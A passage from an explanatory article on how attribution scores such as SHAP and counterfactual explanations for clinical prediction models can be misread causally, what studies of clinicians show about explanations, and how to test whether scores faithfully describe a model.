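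The explanation could not supply the correct value for the asthma term either. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Experts must judge how far to raise it, because the data contain little information about patients with asthma treated at home. Caruana notes that collecting that information would be unethical. The edited model would probably fit the historical death rates of patients with asthma less well, but be safer for deciding whom to admit.

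Deleting the input and retraining the model might not remove the pattern, because the 46 inputs also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could recover some of the same information from them.

### Predictions used to choose a treatment

The pneumonia project needed to know each patient's risk if doctors sent that patient home. Van Geloven and colleagues call this a potential risk, meaning the risk under a specified treatment decision. They examine three common ways of handling treatment when developing a model and find that none reliably estimates potential risks from ordinary patient records. The example with 1,000 patients shows why:

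| How developers handle the treatment | Model's prediction | Potential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Include it as an input | 25% if treated, 16% if untreated | 17.5% if treated, 25% if untreated |
| Train only on untreated patients | 16% | 25% if untreated |
| Ignore it | 20.5% | 17.5% if treated, 25% if untreated |

Training only on untreated patients fails because most of them have mild disease. Ignoring treatment gives a correct average risk as long as doctors keep treating 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the risk under current care. The prediction stops being correct if doctors use it to change whom they treat.

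Clinical prediction models are often developed using only treated patients, or without accounting for treatment started during follow-up. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received the treatment, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should start it. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when considering statins, was developed without accounting for the people in its data who started statins during follow-up. A low prediction may therefore partly reflect treatment that similar patients later received.

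Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "prediction under interventions". In this approach, developers specify the treatment decision, start follow-up when that decision is made, and adjust for the reasons why doctors treated some patients and not others. If severity were recorded, this would recover the 17.5% and 25% in the example. With ordinary records, developers must assume that no important reason for treatment is missing. Purely predictive methods can estimate potential risks only with data from randomised trials, and even then poor adherence or dropout can cause problems.

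Even with such a model, not every attribution score would have a causal meaning. Carriero and colleagues point out that the necessary assumptions usually hold for at most one variable, such as the treatment the developers studied.

### Mediators

A mediator is a step on the path from a cause to an outcome. In an example from Carriero and colleagues, smoking raises blood pressure, which damages the kidneys. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have hypertension, that 20% of people with hypertension and 5% of those without it develop kidney disease, and that smoking has no other effect on the kidneys. The risk of kidney disease is then 14% for smokers and 9.5% for non-smokers, so smoking raises it by 4.5 percentage points. A model that includes both inputs can predict this risk exactly from hypertension alone, in which case its interventional score for smoking is zero.

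Carriero and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which they set the true causes. They trained an XGBoost model to diagnose kidney disease in 20,000 simulated hospital patients. The model was well calibrated in another 100,000, with an ROC-AUC of 0.80. Of the four inputs, smoking had the least influence on the predictions, although it was a cause of the disease. An insulin prescription had no effect on the disease but had the strongest association with it, because diabetes, which leads to both, was missing from the inputs.

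In the simulation, age raised the risk of kidney disease, but the SHAP values suggested that older patients were at lower risk. This was because the data included only hospital patients, and both age and kidney disease made people more likely to be in hospital. A young person in hospital was therefore more likely to have kidney disease than an older one, who might be there for many other reasons. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a similar reversal in models of patients with heart conditions, where obesity appears to protect against death. They warn against concluding that these patients should gain weight.

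The simulation shows that a model can predict well while its attribution scores misrepresent the causes of disease. The simulation's designers chose the causal structure, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

When a model adjusts for a mediator, a condition through which a risk factor causes harm, the risk factor can look safer than it is. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a study of more than 17 million British adults in which smokers had a lower adjusted rate of death from covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also adjusted for respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, and this probably hid some of smoking's harm. The study's researchers warned against a causal reading, but some policymakers still took smoking to be protective, and France came close to leaving smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

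### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list the results for every variable in a regression model in one table, usually the second. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) gave that name to the mistake of reading all of these results as the same kind of effect.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. The researchers adjust for smoking and age, because both may affect the chance of infection as well as the risk of stroke:

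log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

If these are the only relevant variables and the model is correct, β₁ is the total effect of HIV. β₂ is only part of the effect of smoking, because it leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. β₃ leaves out the effects of age that act through smoking or HIV.

If an unrecorded factor influences both smoking and stroke, β₁ is still a valid estimate for HIV, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only route from the unrecorded factor to HIV. But the coefficients for smoking (β₂) and age (β₃) in the same equation are now confounded. The age coefficient is affected because comparing people with the same smoking status creates an association between age and the unrecorded factor.

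Interventional Shapley values for such a model use the same coefficients, so a ranked list of SHAP scores has the same problem as the table. The list does not even show which input is the exposure the researchers designed the model to study. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the usual remedy, which is generally to use a different model to estimate the effect of a different exposure.

### Counterfactual explanations and advice

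A counterfactual explanation is a change to the inputs, usually a small one, that would move the model's output past a chosen threshold. If a clinic defined high risk as 12% or more, removing blood pressure medication from the inputs could move the woman in the PREDICT example from high to low risk. This is a correct counterfactual explanation of the model, but telling her to stop taking the medication would be very bad medical advice.

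Carriero and colleagues consider a patient whose cardiologist has used SCORE-2 and told them that their cardiovascular risk is high. They argue that the patient would ask why the risk is high and how to lower it, and that both questions are causal. They base this on reasoning, not a survey of patients. Some people may only want to know how likely the disease is, or whether the doctor entered their details correctly, and neither question requires a causal answer.

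Two of SCORE-2's inputs, blood pressure and cholesterol, are common targets of treatment. A counterfactual explanation that lowered either one would often match good advice, but the advice is good because trials have tested treatments that lower them. A search through the model's inputs would produce the same kind of explanation for a factor that no one had tested.

Editing an input also leaves the rest of the record unchanged. In the kidney example, changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" does not alter the prediction, because the edited patient still has hypertension. Counterfactual explanations would therefore never include giving up smoking, even though smoking causes some of the disease. A person who has just stopped smoking also differs from the people recorded as non-smokers, many of whom may never have smoked.

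A counterfactual explanation can be used as advice if there is separate evidence that the patient can make the change it describes, that the change would lower the patient's actual risk, and that it would not do more harm than good.

### Causal disclaimers and counselling

Some papers disclaim a causal reading of SHAP scores but also propose uses that are hard to separate from one. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,773 fertility treatment cycles, each starting with the retrieval of a woman's eggs. Its model predicts whether the resulting embryos will lead to at least one live birth. The woman's age had the largest mean absolute SHAP score (0.494), followed by embryo quality (0.451).

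Fu and colleagues explain that attribution scores measure statistical association within the model. A high score for embryo quality, for example, is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth. They then propose using the scores to counsel individual patients, such as an older woman with high-quality embryos.

These statements are compatible if the counselling is only about prognosis. The model was well calibrated for women over 40, with an average prediction of 8.3% and an observed birth rate of 9.2%. A doctor could tell a woman in this group her predicted chance without making a causal claim or using the SHAP scores.

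However, fertility counselling also involves decisions, and several of the model's eight inputs are decisions made by doctors and patients, including the treatment protocol, the number of embryos transferred, and whether the transfer is fresh or frozen. Clinics may freeze all the embryos of a woman who has produced many eggs, and having many eggs may itself give her a better chance of a birth. A favourable score for a frozen transfer could then reflect which women had one rather than any benefit from freezing.

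The embryo quality input has a similar problem. It combines the quality of the embryos with the number transferred:

| Grade | Embryos transferred | High-quality embryos | Mean SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | +0.42 |

A couple with two high-quality embryos might see that grade 5 scores higher than grade 3 and ask to have both transferred at once. The score does not show that this would improve their overall chance, which already includes later transfers of frozen embryos from the same retrieval. The outcome also does not distinguish a single birth from twins, which carry more risk. Fu and colleagues warn against reading their grades as a measure of a single embryo's quality, but their counselling example does not separate predicting the outcome from choosing a treatment.

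The same tension appears in *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 254 patients with a brain haemorrhage. Its methods section, headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", describes a diagram of hypothesised causal pathways and a counterfactual analysis of borderline patients, and ends by stating that SHAP does not infer causality. Eight of the model's 14 inputs are mathematical features of the brain scan, which a doctor cannot treat directly.

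Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, built a model to find people aged 35 to 45 who might have calcium in their coronary arteries and benefit from lifestyle advice. The five most influential inputs were age, sex, hypertension, pulse and fatty liver disease. Smoking was not among them, although 40% of people with calcium in the training data smoked, compared with 18% of those without it. Pulse ranked fourth, although its median was almost the same in both groups (79 and 80 beats per minute). The ranking depends on what each input adds to the others, so it is a poor guide to what a doctor should discuss with patients, though it may still be useful for choosing whom to invite.

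### Shapley values that use a causal graph

One reply to these criticisms is to put causal knowledge into the attribution method. An analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Causal Shapley values then define the output for a set of known inputs S as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here "do" means setting the inputs in S to the patient's values and letting the inputs they causally affect change accordingly. Asymmetric Shapley values instead average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so by design they do not satisfy Shapley's equal-treatment condition.

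In the kidney example, suppose that half the population smokes. The average predicted risk is 11.75%, and the prediction for a smoker with hypertension is 20%. The methods divide the difference of 8.25 percentage points as follows:

| Method | Smoking | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 0 | 8.25 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.125 | 7.125 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 2.25 | 6.00 |

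Setting smoking to "yes" raises the average prediction from 11.75% to 14%, because it makes hypertension more common. The asymmetric method gives smoking all 2.25 percentage points of this increase. The causal method gives it half, because it also counts the order in which hypertension is set first, where smoking adds nothing. For someone who wants to know how a patient's history led to a high prediction, either result is more informative than a score of zero for smoking.

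The scores depend on the graph being correct. If poverty caused both smoking and hypertension, and smoking had no effect on blood pressure, the data could look the same but smoking's causal Shapley value would be zero. Researchers therefore have to use knowledge from outside the data to choose between the two graphs. They may be able to draw a defensible graph for four inputs, but they are unlikely to manage it for every code in BERT-LER's vocabulary.

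A correct graph of the inputs does not remove confounding between an input and the outcome. In the example of 1,000 patients whose severity was not recorded, treatment is the model's only input. The average prediction is 20.5% and the prediction for a treated patient is 25%, so every version of the Shapley value gives treatment +4.5 percentage points. These methods explain the model's function, but they do not correct the error of reading that function as a causal effect.

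### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

Caruana and colleagues offer a more modest defence, that attribution can suggest what to investigate. They caution that their models are based on correlation, but say the models give a view of the data that raises questions for further analysis.

The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120. When the researchers checked the data, they found no recorded values in that range. Normal and missing heart rates had apparently both been entered as zero, and together they accounted for 91% of patients. The curve thus led the researchers to a coding practice that anyone using the data would need to know about.

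Slight jumps in predicted risk at about age 67 and again at about 86 are harder to explain. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed people's activity, insurance or access to care, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They say the second jump might also be an accident of the data, and propose training the model on other samples to see whether it persists. That test could rule out an accident, but it could not distinguish retirement from other changes at the same age.

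Attribution is most useful in this role when it leads to a specific claim that someone can check. For chest pain, the claim is that patients with a history of it received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers could compare how soon these patients reached hospital, and how many went to intensive care, with the same figures for equally ill patients without that history. If both groups received the same care, the proposed explanation would be wrong, even though the model's score for chest pain would be unchanged.

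## Clinical importance, and what clinicians infer from scores

Papers on prediction models often call the inputs with the highest attribution scores "important". The word can mean that an input strongly influences the model's output, that it makes the predictions more accurate, that someone could change it, or that it should change a decision about care. An input can be important in one of these senses but not the others.

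### Four meanings of "important"

Consider a hypothetical 84-year-old man who smokes and has diabetes. He takes simvastatin for high cholesterol, and his doctor is about to prescribe the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, so taking both can cause severe muscle damage. A model that predicts hospital admission with heart failure might treat his record as follows:

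| Entry | Attribution score | Loss of ROC-AUC if developers retrain without it | Can anyone change it? | What the doctor should do today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 84 | +0.90 | 0.040 | No | Nothing |
| Type 2 diabetes | +0.30 | 0.000 | Partly, with treatment | Nothing new |
| Smoking | +0.10 | 0.002 | Yes | Offer help with stopping |
| Simvastatin | +0.02 | 0.000 | Yes | Choose another antibiotic or pause the simvastatin |

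Age has by far the largest score, but nobody can change it. Simvastatin is the reason the doctor should not write the prescription, but its score is close to zero. A more accurate model would not correct this, because the danger is muscle damage and the model predicts heart failure.

Whether a factor can be modified is also a separate question from whether it can change a decision. The man's age cannot be modified, but it might affect the dose of a drug or the decision to operate. He could stop smoking, but a doctor would offer to help him stop whatever his predicted risk, so the score for smoking makes no difference to that decision.

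When treatment depends on a risk threshold, the same score can change the decision for one patient but not for another. Suppose a clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and its model adds up entries in log-odds. For the hypothetical woman with a 12% risk, deleting the diabetes entry of +0.28 would lower the prediction to 9.4%, and she would no longer qualify for treatment. For a patient at 40%, the same deletion would lower the prediction to 34%, and the patient would still qualify.

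Published studies often explain a model's predictions without linking the explanations to a decision. *Machine Learning in Myasthenia Gravis*, a review of models for an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles, describes a study that reported SHAP scores without defining what should trigger action. The review recommends that developers define these triggers when they design the explanations.

### Removing an input and retraining the model

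The added predictive value of an input is

performance of a model trained with the input − performance of a model trained without it

where both models make predictions for new patients. An attribution score describes one fixed model. Retraining produces a second model, in which other inputs can take over the work of the missing one.

Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have a diabetes code, and that the same half have a prescription for metformin. The outcome rate is 20% in this half and 5% in the other. A model that uses only the diabetes code predicts both rates correctly and has an ROC-AUC of 0.67. An analyst could then make three different changes:

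- Deleting the code from one patient's record lowers the prediction from 20% to 5%. The code's score against an empty entry is therefore +1.56 in log-odds.
- Retraining without the code produces a model that uses metformin instead. Every prediction is the same as before, and so is the ROC-AUC.
- Retraining without the code or the prescription produces a model that predicts 12.5% for everyone, with an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

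The code has a large score but no added value, because metformin provides the same information. Carriero and colleagues likewise describe smoking and hypertension as largely interchangeable for prediction in their kidney simulation.

An input can have large scores even if it makes predictions worse. If a model has learned a chance pattern in its training data, such as a few extra deaths among patients admitted on a Tuesday, its output will depend on the day of admission. Retraining the model without the day would improve predictions for new patients. This cannot be detected from the scores, because they are calculated without using outcomes.

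Added value is also measured across a whole population, so a rare code may greatly change the prediction for the few patients who have it but barely affect the ROC-AUC. Rankings by mean absolute score also favour common inputs, but they do not measure added value. For example, the high-scoring terms from clinical notes in the study by Kotula and colleagues did not meaningfully improve prediction.

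### What clinicians say about explanations

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation in a survey of 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. The model was a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The three types were attributions computed with integrated gradients, counterfactuals showing which values would have to change to bring the patient below the 95th percentile of risk, and rules listing conditions sufficient to keep the patient above it.

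Each participant saw five synthetic patients, all of whom the model had flagged as high-risk. For each patient, participants read a table of results and listed the five features they thought most indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise the list after each one. They also rated their agreement with statements about trust and understanding, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

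| Average response | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of changes to the list of five features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend them as the main type of explanation in clinical systems. However, the advantage was small, and the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type again at the end of the survey.

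The ratings also do not show whether the extra trust was justified. Participants reported their own understanding but were not tested on it, for example by having to predict how the model's prediction would change if the record changed. The survey included no patient whom the model had wrongly flagged, so participants had no chance to distrust a bad prediction.

People may prefer one explanation method over another partly because of its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP and a simpler method, which removes one input at a time, on medical students and members of the public. Participants said they trusted and understood the simpler method more, but this seemed to come mainly from a preference for text over charts.

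*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for surgery before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation in words than when it came alone or with only SHAP scores, but greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is right.

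In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular staff, many participants felt that the SHAP charts matched their experience, which may be one reason clinicians like attribution scores. One was reassured to see NT-proBNP, a natriuretic peptide, at the top because they would have guessed it. This participant was judging whether the ranking was plausible, and would have been equally reassured by a model that responded only to the test having been ordered. Another participant said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

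### Whether explanations improve decisions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was to be the cause.

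Each participant saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. About half the participants also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

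| Model | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased models, explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2), so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

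Jabbour and colleagues used images, so their result may not apply directly to scores on medical codes. In their study, a clinician would have to see the highlighted bones, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount the prediction. But a clinician reading a list of codes has to make the same kind of inference, usually in less time than a survey allows.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with health records in which explanations affected clinicians' confidence more than their accuracy. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared their doses with those chosen by three specialists. The explanations were a version of Shapley values that also scores pairs of inputs.

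| Assistance | Average error in dose (units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation to the AI dose did not significantly reduce the error. The clinicians saw the same cases at each stage, with at least a week between stages, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the scores among the inputs without telling the clinicians. The benefit, calculated from accuracy and confidence together, shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The clinicians evidently used the explanations' content, and the less experienced ones could not reliably tell when it was nonsense.

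To produce the correct explanations in this study, He, Ying and colleagues constrained the calculation so that the scores would agree with medical knowledge. This raised the overlap between the top ten inputs and specialists' choices from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints applied only to the explanation, not to the model that chose the dose. If that model responded to blood glucose in the wrong direction, the constraints could hide the error from the clinician.

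Written explanations can be even more persuasive. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports an experiment in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, lay participants' accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if a language model also explained it. Wrong advice misled physicians less. The explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the answer alone did, but they brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which is useful when deciding whether to ask for a second opinion.

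Reviews report more favourable results, although these depend partly on which comparisons the reviews include. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. In one of its examples, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but that gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation.

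The choice of cases matters too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow it would have improved their accuracy. In Orlowska's thesis on a system that recommended hospital or home care for patients with covid-19, clinicians complied with 86% of explained predictions, although only 50% were correct. The thesis compared three kinds of explanation only with one another, so it does not show how often clinicians would have complied without an explanation.

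*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from this literature that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The experiments with incorrect advice, which matter most for safety, largely support this conclusion.

### Influence mistaken for cause or risk

None of these experiments reports a direct test of whether clinicians mistake an input's influence on the model for a cause of disease or an amount of risk. They measure trust, acceptance, self-reported understanding, and the accuracy of a diagnosis or dose. Whether a clinician chooses the right dose does not show whether they read the scores correctly, because either can happen without the other.

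Brown and colleagues come closest to testing whether clinicians confuse a feature's influence on the model with its importance to the patient's risk. Their participants listed the features they thought indicated a high risk in the patient, then saw how much each feature had influenced the model. They sometimes changed their lists, using information about the model to revise a belief about the patient. Brown and colleagues regard such changes as a sign that explanations can improve decisions by drawing attention to important features. That may be true if a participant had overlooked an abnormal result. But the study had no correct list to compare the participants' lists with, so the changes could equally have resulted from confusion.

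In one of the paper's examples, the concentration of oxygen that staff were giving a patient had a score of 4.5. The researchers had rescaled the scores to standard deviations from the average score, so this number is not a probability or log-odds. The counterfactual explanation for the same patient listed a lower oxygen concentration among the changes that would reduce the predicted risk. Staff give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so turning it down could be dangerous. The survey did not ask whether participants thought that turning it down would help.

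Researchers could easily add a direct test by showing clinicians a score for a treatment and asking what would happen to the patient if staff stopped the treatment. To test whether clinicians confuse scores with risk, researchers could show them the same list of scores with two different reference outputs and ask for the patient's predicted risk each time.

Developers who publish attribution scores seldom know how readers will interpret them. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* acknowledges that clinicians may misinterpret SHAP explanations if they have not been trained to read them, and that the study did not evaluate how clinicians understood or used the explanations.

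### The case for unexplained models

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that explanations may not provide what medical decisions require and can lead to misplaced trust. Its central claim is that people find it hard not to interpret an explanation as causal, even when it only describes a model.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from the British research hub CHAI, gives an example. A model identifies a patient as at risk of sepsis, and the software lists low blood pressure as the leading contributor. The clinician naturally infers that sepsis caused the pressure to drop. That may be true, but the score shows only that the model used blood pressure to make its prediction.

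According to *In humble defence*, reading attribution scores causally can make clinicians more confident in a poor model when its explanation agrees with what they already believe (confirmation bias), or lead them to reject a good model when its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. In the kidney simulation, for example, a doctor might reject a well-calibrated model because its scores linked older age to lower risk, although that pattern was correct for the hospital patients the model was built for.

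The paper proposes instead to base trust on rigorous validation of the predictions and on impact studies, which test whether using a model improves shared decisions between patients and clinicians. Medicine similarly accepts some drugs once trials show that they work, before anyone knows how. The experiments with clinicians give this position some support, because explanations have raised confidence more reliably than accuracy, but they do not show that this happened because clinicians read the scores as causal.

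CHAI is less pessimistic about clinicians, arguing that they deal with subtle distinctions all the time and can judge how useful explanations are once they know the danger. This hope is reasonable, but a warning may not be enough on a busy ward. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* makes a different objection, that a model's benefits depend on how physicians and patients interpret its output, so a less accurate model that they understand could do more good than a more accurate one that they don't. An impact study could settle which of two particular models does more good.

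### Explanations for developers and for disputes

Validation can miss errors that an explanation reveals. The pneumonia model's association between asthma and low risk was accurate for past patients, so checking it against their outcomes would have supported it. An impact study might have exposed the danger, but only after hospitals had begun to send patients with asthma home. CHAI describes a model that correctly identified a brain scan as cancerous but relied on the eyeball rather than the tumour. Any measure of accuracy would count that as a success. Such errors led researchers to remove eyes and skulls from scans before training.

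A surprising score is a reason to check whether the pattern behind it will persist once people use the model, but it does not prove that the model is faulty. The age pattern in the kidney simulation should persist in similar hospital patients, but the asthma pattern would not persist if hospitals changed which patients received intensive care.

Developers are better placed than bedside clinicians to make this check. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) recommend that developers examine feature importance across all patients before clinical evaluation, though they note that this does not replace user studies. Such a check could reveal, for example, that a sepsis model relies heavily on inputs unrelated to the known biology of sepsis. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for cardiac surgery, also describes SHAP as useful for detecting implausible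 behaviour but warns that explanations can be unstable.

Biases like those in the X-ray models are easier to detect across many patients, because a clinician who sees one heatmap might dismiss some highlighted bone as noise. A developer who reviews a thousand heatmaps could notice that the highlights kept falling on bone in patients over 80, and then test whether the predictions changed with age alone.

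Explanations can also help doctors and patients find errors in a medical record, without interpreting the scores causally. Suppose a clerk enters a diabetes code in the wrong patient's record. Validating the model cannot reveal this error, because even an excellent model will give a poor prediction from a false record. If the code appears near the top of the list of scores, the doctor or the patient can challenge it, correct the record and run the model again. The list is less helpful when a diagnosis is missing, because software that scores only the codes in the record will not show it.

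## Testing whether scores describe the model

Attribution scores must describe the model accurately to help a developer find a fault like the pneumonia model's asthma pattern, or a patient find a wrong code in their record. Scores can look plausible without being accurate, so analysts have to test them by changing the model's inputs or the model itself.

### A definition with two conditions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, such as removing an entry, and a tolerance for error. Scores are faithful if they meet two conditions:

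- **Agreement.** The scores predict the effects that an analyst observes when making those interventions, within the tolerance.
- **Validity.** The developers trained the model on the kind of altered input that the interventions produce, or explicitly regularised it to handle such input.

The earlier example with two codes shows why the interventions and the tolerance matter. Deleting both codes lowers the output by exactly the sum of their Shapley values, but deleting either one alone lowers it by 0.10 more than its score. With a tolerance of 0.05, the scores are accurate enough to predict the effect of deleting both codes but not the effect of deleting only one.

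The validity condition rules out many common tests. If a model has never received a record with an entry blanked out, its output for such a record may reflect how unusual the input is more than the entry's usual role. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that uses this definition to present its language model, Steerling-8B. That model is trained on text with words hidden at random, so inputs with hidden words are not unusual for it. The definition therefore suits the company's product, but it addresses a real problem.

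Health-record models may partly meet the condition. BERT-LER, the asthma model, was pretrained with 15% of the tokens hidden, so a hidden code is probably closer to its training data than the vector of zeros that its developers used as a reference. But a model that works with 15% of a record hidden may not work with 90% hidden, and BERT-LER's later training on asthma outcomes may not have included hidden codes.

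### Deleting and keeping codes

Suppose a patient's record contains five codes, in this order: hypertension, diabetes, influenza vaccination, natriuretic peptide test, furosemide. A model's output is 0.05 for an empty record. Diabetes adds 0.08, hypertension adds 0.02 and the vaccination adds nothing. Either furosemide or the peptide test adds 0.15, but both together add no more than one alone. The output for the full record is 0.30.

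An analyst can test a ranking of these codes as follows:

1. Choose the two codes with the highest scores.
2. Delete them and run the model on the other three. The fall in output is the comprehensiveness of the ranking, and a large fall is a good result.
3. Restore the record, then delete everything except the two chosen codes. The fall in output is the sufficiency, and a small fall is a good result, because it means that the chosen codes almost reproduce the original output.

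| Codes chosen | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furosemide and peptide test | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Diabetes and furosemide | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Hypertension and vaccination | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The last pair does badly on both tests, as a random choice often would. The other two pairs each do best on one test. Furosemide and the peptide test are interchangeable in this model, so the analyst has to delete both to make the output fall sharply, but needs to keep only one to maintain it.

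The exact Shapley values are 0.08 for diabetes, 0.075 each for furosemide and the peptide test, 0.02 for hypertension and zero for the vaccination. A ranking by these values would put diabetes first and one of the two interchangeable codes second. It would therefore score lower on the comprehensiveness test than a list that leaves out diabetes, even though the Shapley values are correct.

These tests also use only the order in which the scores rank the codes. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the results, so a good result does not show that a score of +0.62 is the right size.

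A bigger concern is that deleting codes can produce records unlike those in the training data. Deleting a diabetes code may leave insulin prescriptions and years of blood sugar tests without the diagnosis, a combination that would be rare in the training data. Keeping only two codes leaves an almost empty record. A large fall in the model's output could come from the loss of the deleted codes or from the model's response to an unusual record.

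Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, compare three ways to remove a measurement from an intensive-care record. They delete it, replace it with the median from the training data, or replace it with the same patient's nearest value in time. They prefer the nearest value because it gives the most realistic records. This works for a heart rate that staff measure every hour, but not for a diagnosis that appears once. The median does not help with diagnoses either, because most patients lack any given diagnosis and the median is therefore "absent".

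Researchers can instead retrain the model on records without the deleted codes. Records without those codes then resemble the training data, but the test describes the retrained model, not the original. Measuring added predictive value has the same limitation.

The choice of replacement can also favour one attribution method. A test that replaces codes with empty entries gives an advantage to a method that measures scores from an empty entry over one that measures them from an average patient. The lending experiment by Chen and colleagues favoured one method in this way, and they recognised that this made the result almost inevitable.

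### Random weights, planted signals and repeated runs

In another test, the analyst keeps the patient's record the same, replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, and calculates the scores again. If the ranking barely changes, the scores cannot depend much on what the model learned. This can happen if a method gives high scores to extreme test results regardless of how the model uses them. Sarpong and Commey include failures of such "sanity checks" among the known problems of attribution methods.

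Passing this test is weak evidence, because the scores only have to change. A method that gave every code the opposite of its correct score would pass too.

Planting a signal in the training data gives the analyst a known answer to check the scores against. For example, an analyst could add a made-up code to 5% of the training records, label most of those patients as having the outcome, and train a model. After confirming that the model responds to the code, the analyst would check whether the code gets a high score. The confirmation is necessary because a low score would be correct if the model had not learned the signal.

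*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether attribution methods could identify which of a model's internal features changed when its input was edited. The model was GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and the inputs were film reviews. Each edit either added a clause that expressed an opinion to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried the opinion. The model's output moved in the expected direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. The ROC-AUC for identifying the changed features was 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, which is close to chance.

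Nobody has shown that health-record models behave in the same way, but if they did, attribution would be better at showing the influence of a code that is present than of one that is missing. Even a method that found every planted code might struggle with real records, where information about diabetes is spread over dozens of related entries.

Analysts can also test whether scores stay stable when they make a small change to the record, such as moving a prescription by one day, or retrain the model from a different random start. Stable scores are easier to use but not necessarily accurate, since a method that always ranked age first would be stable even if the model ignored age.

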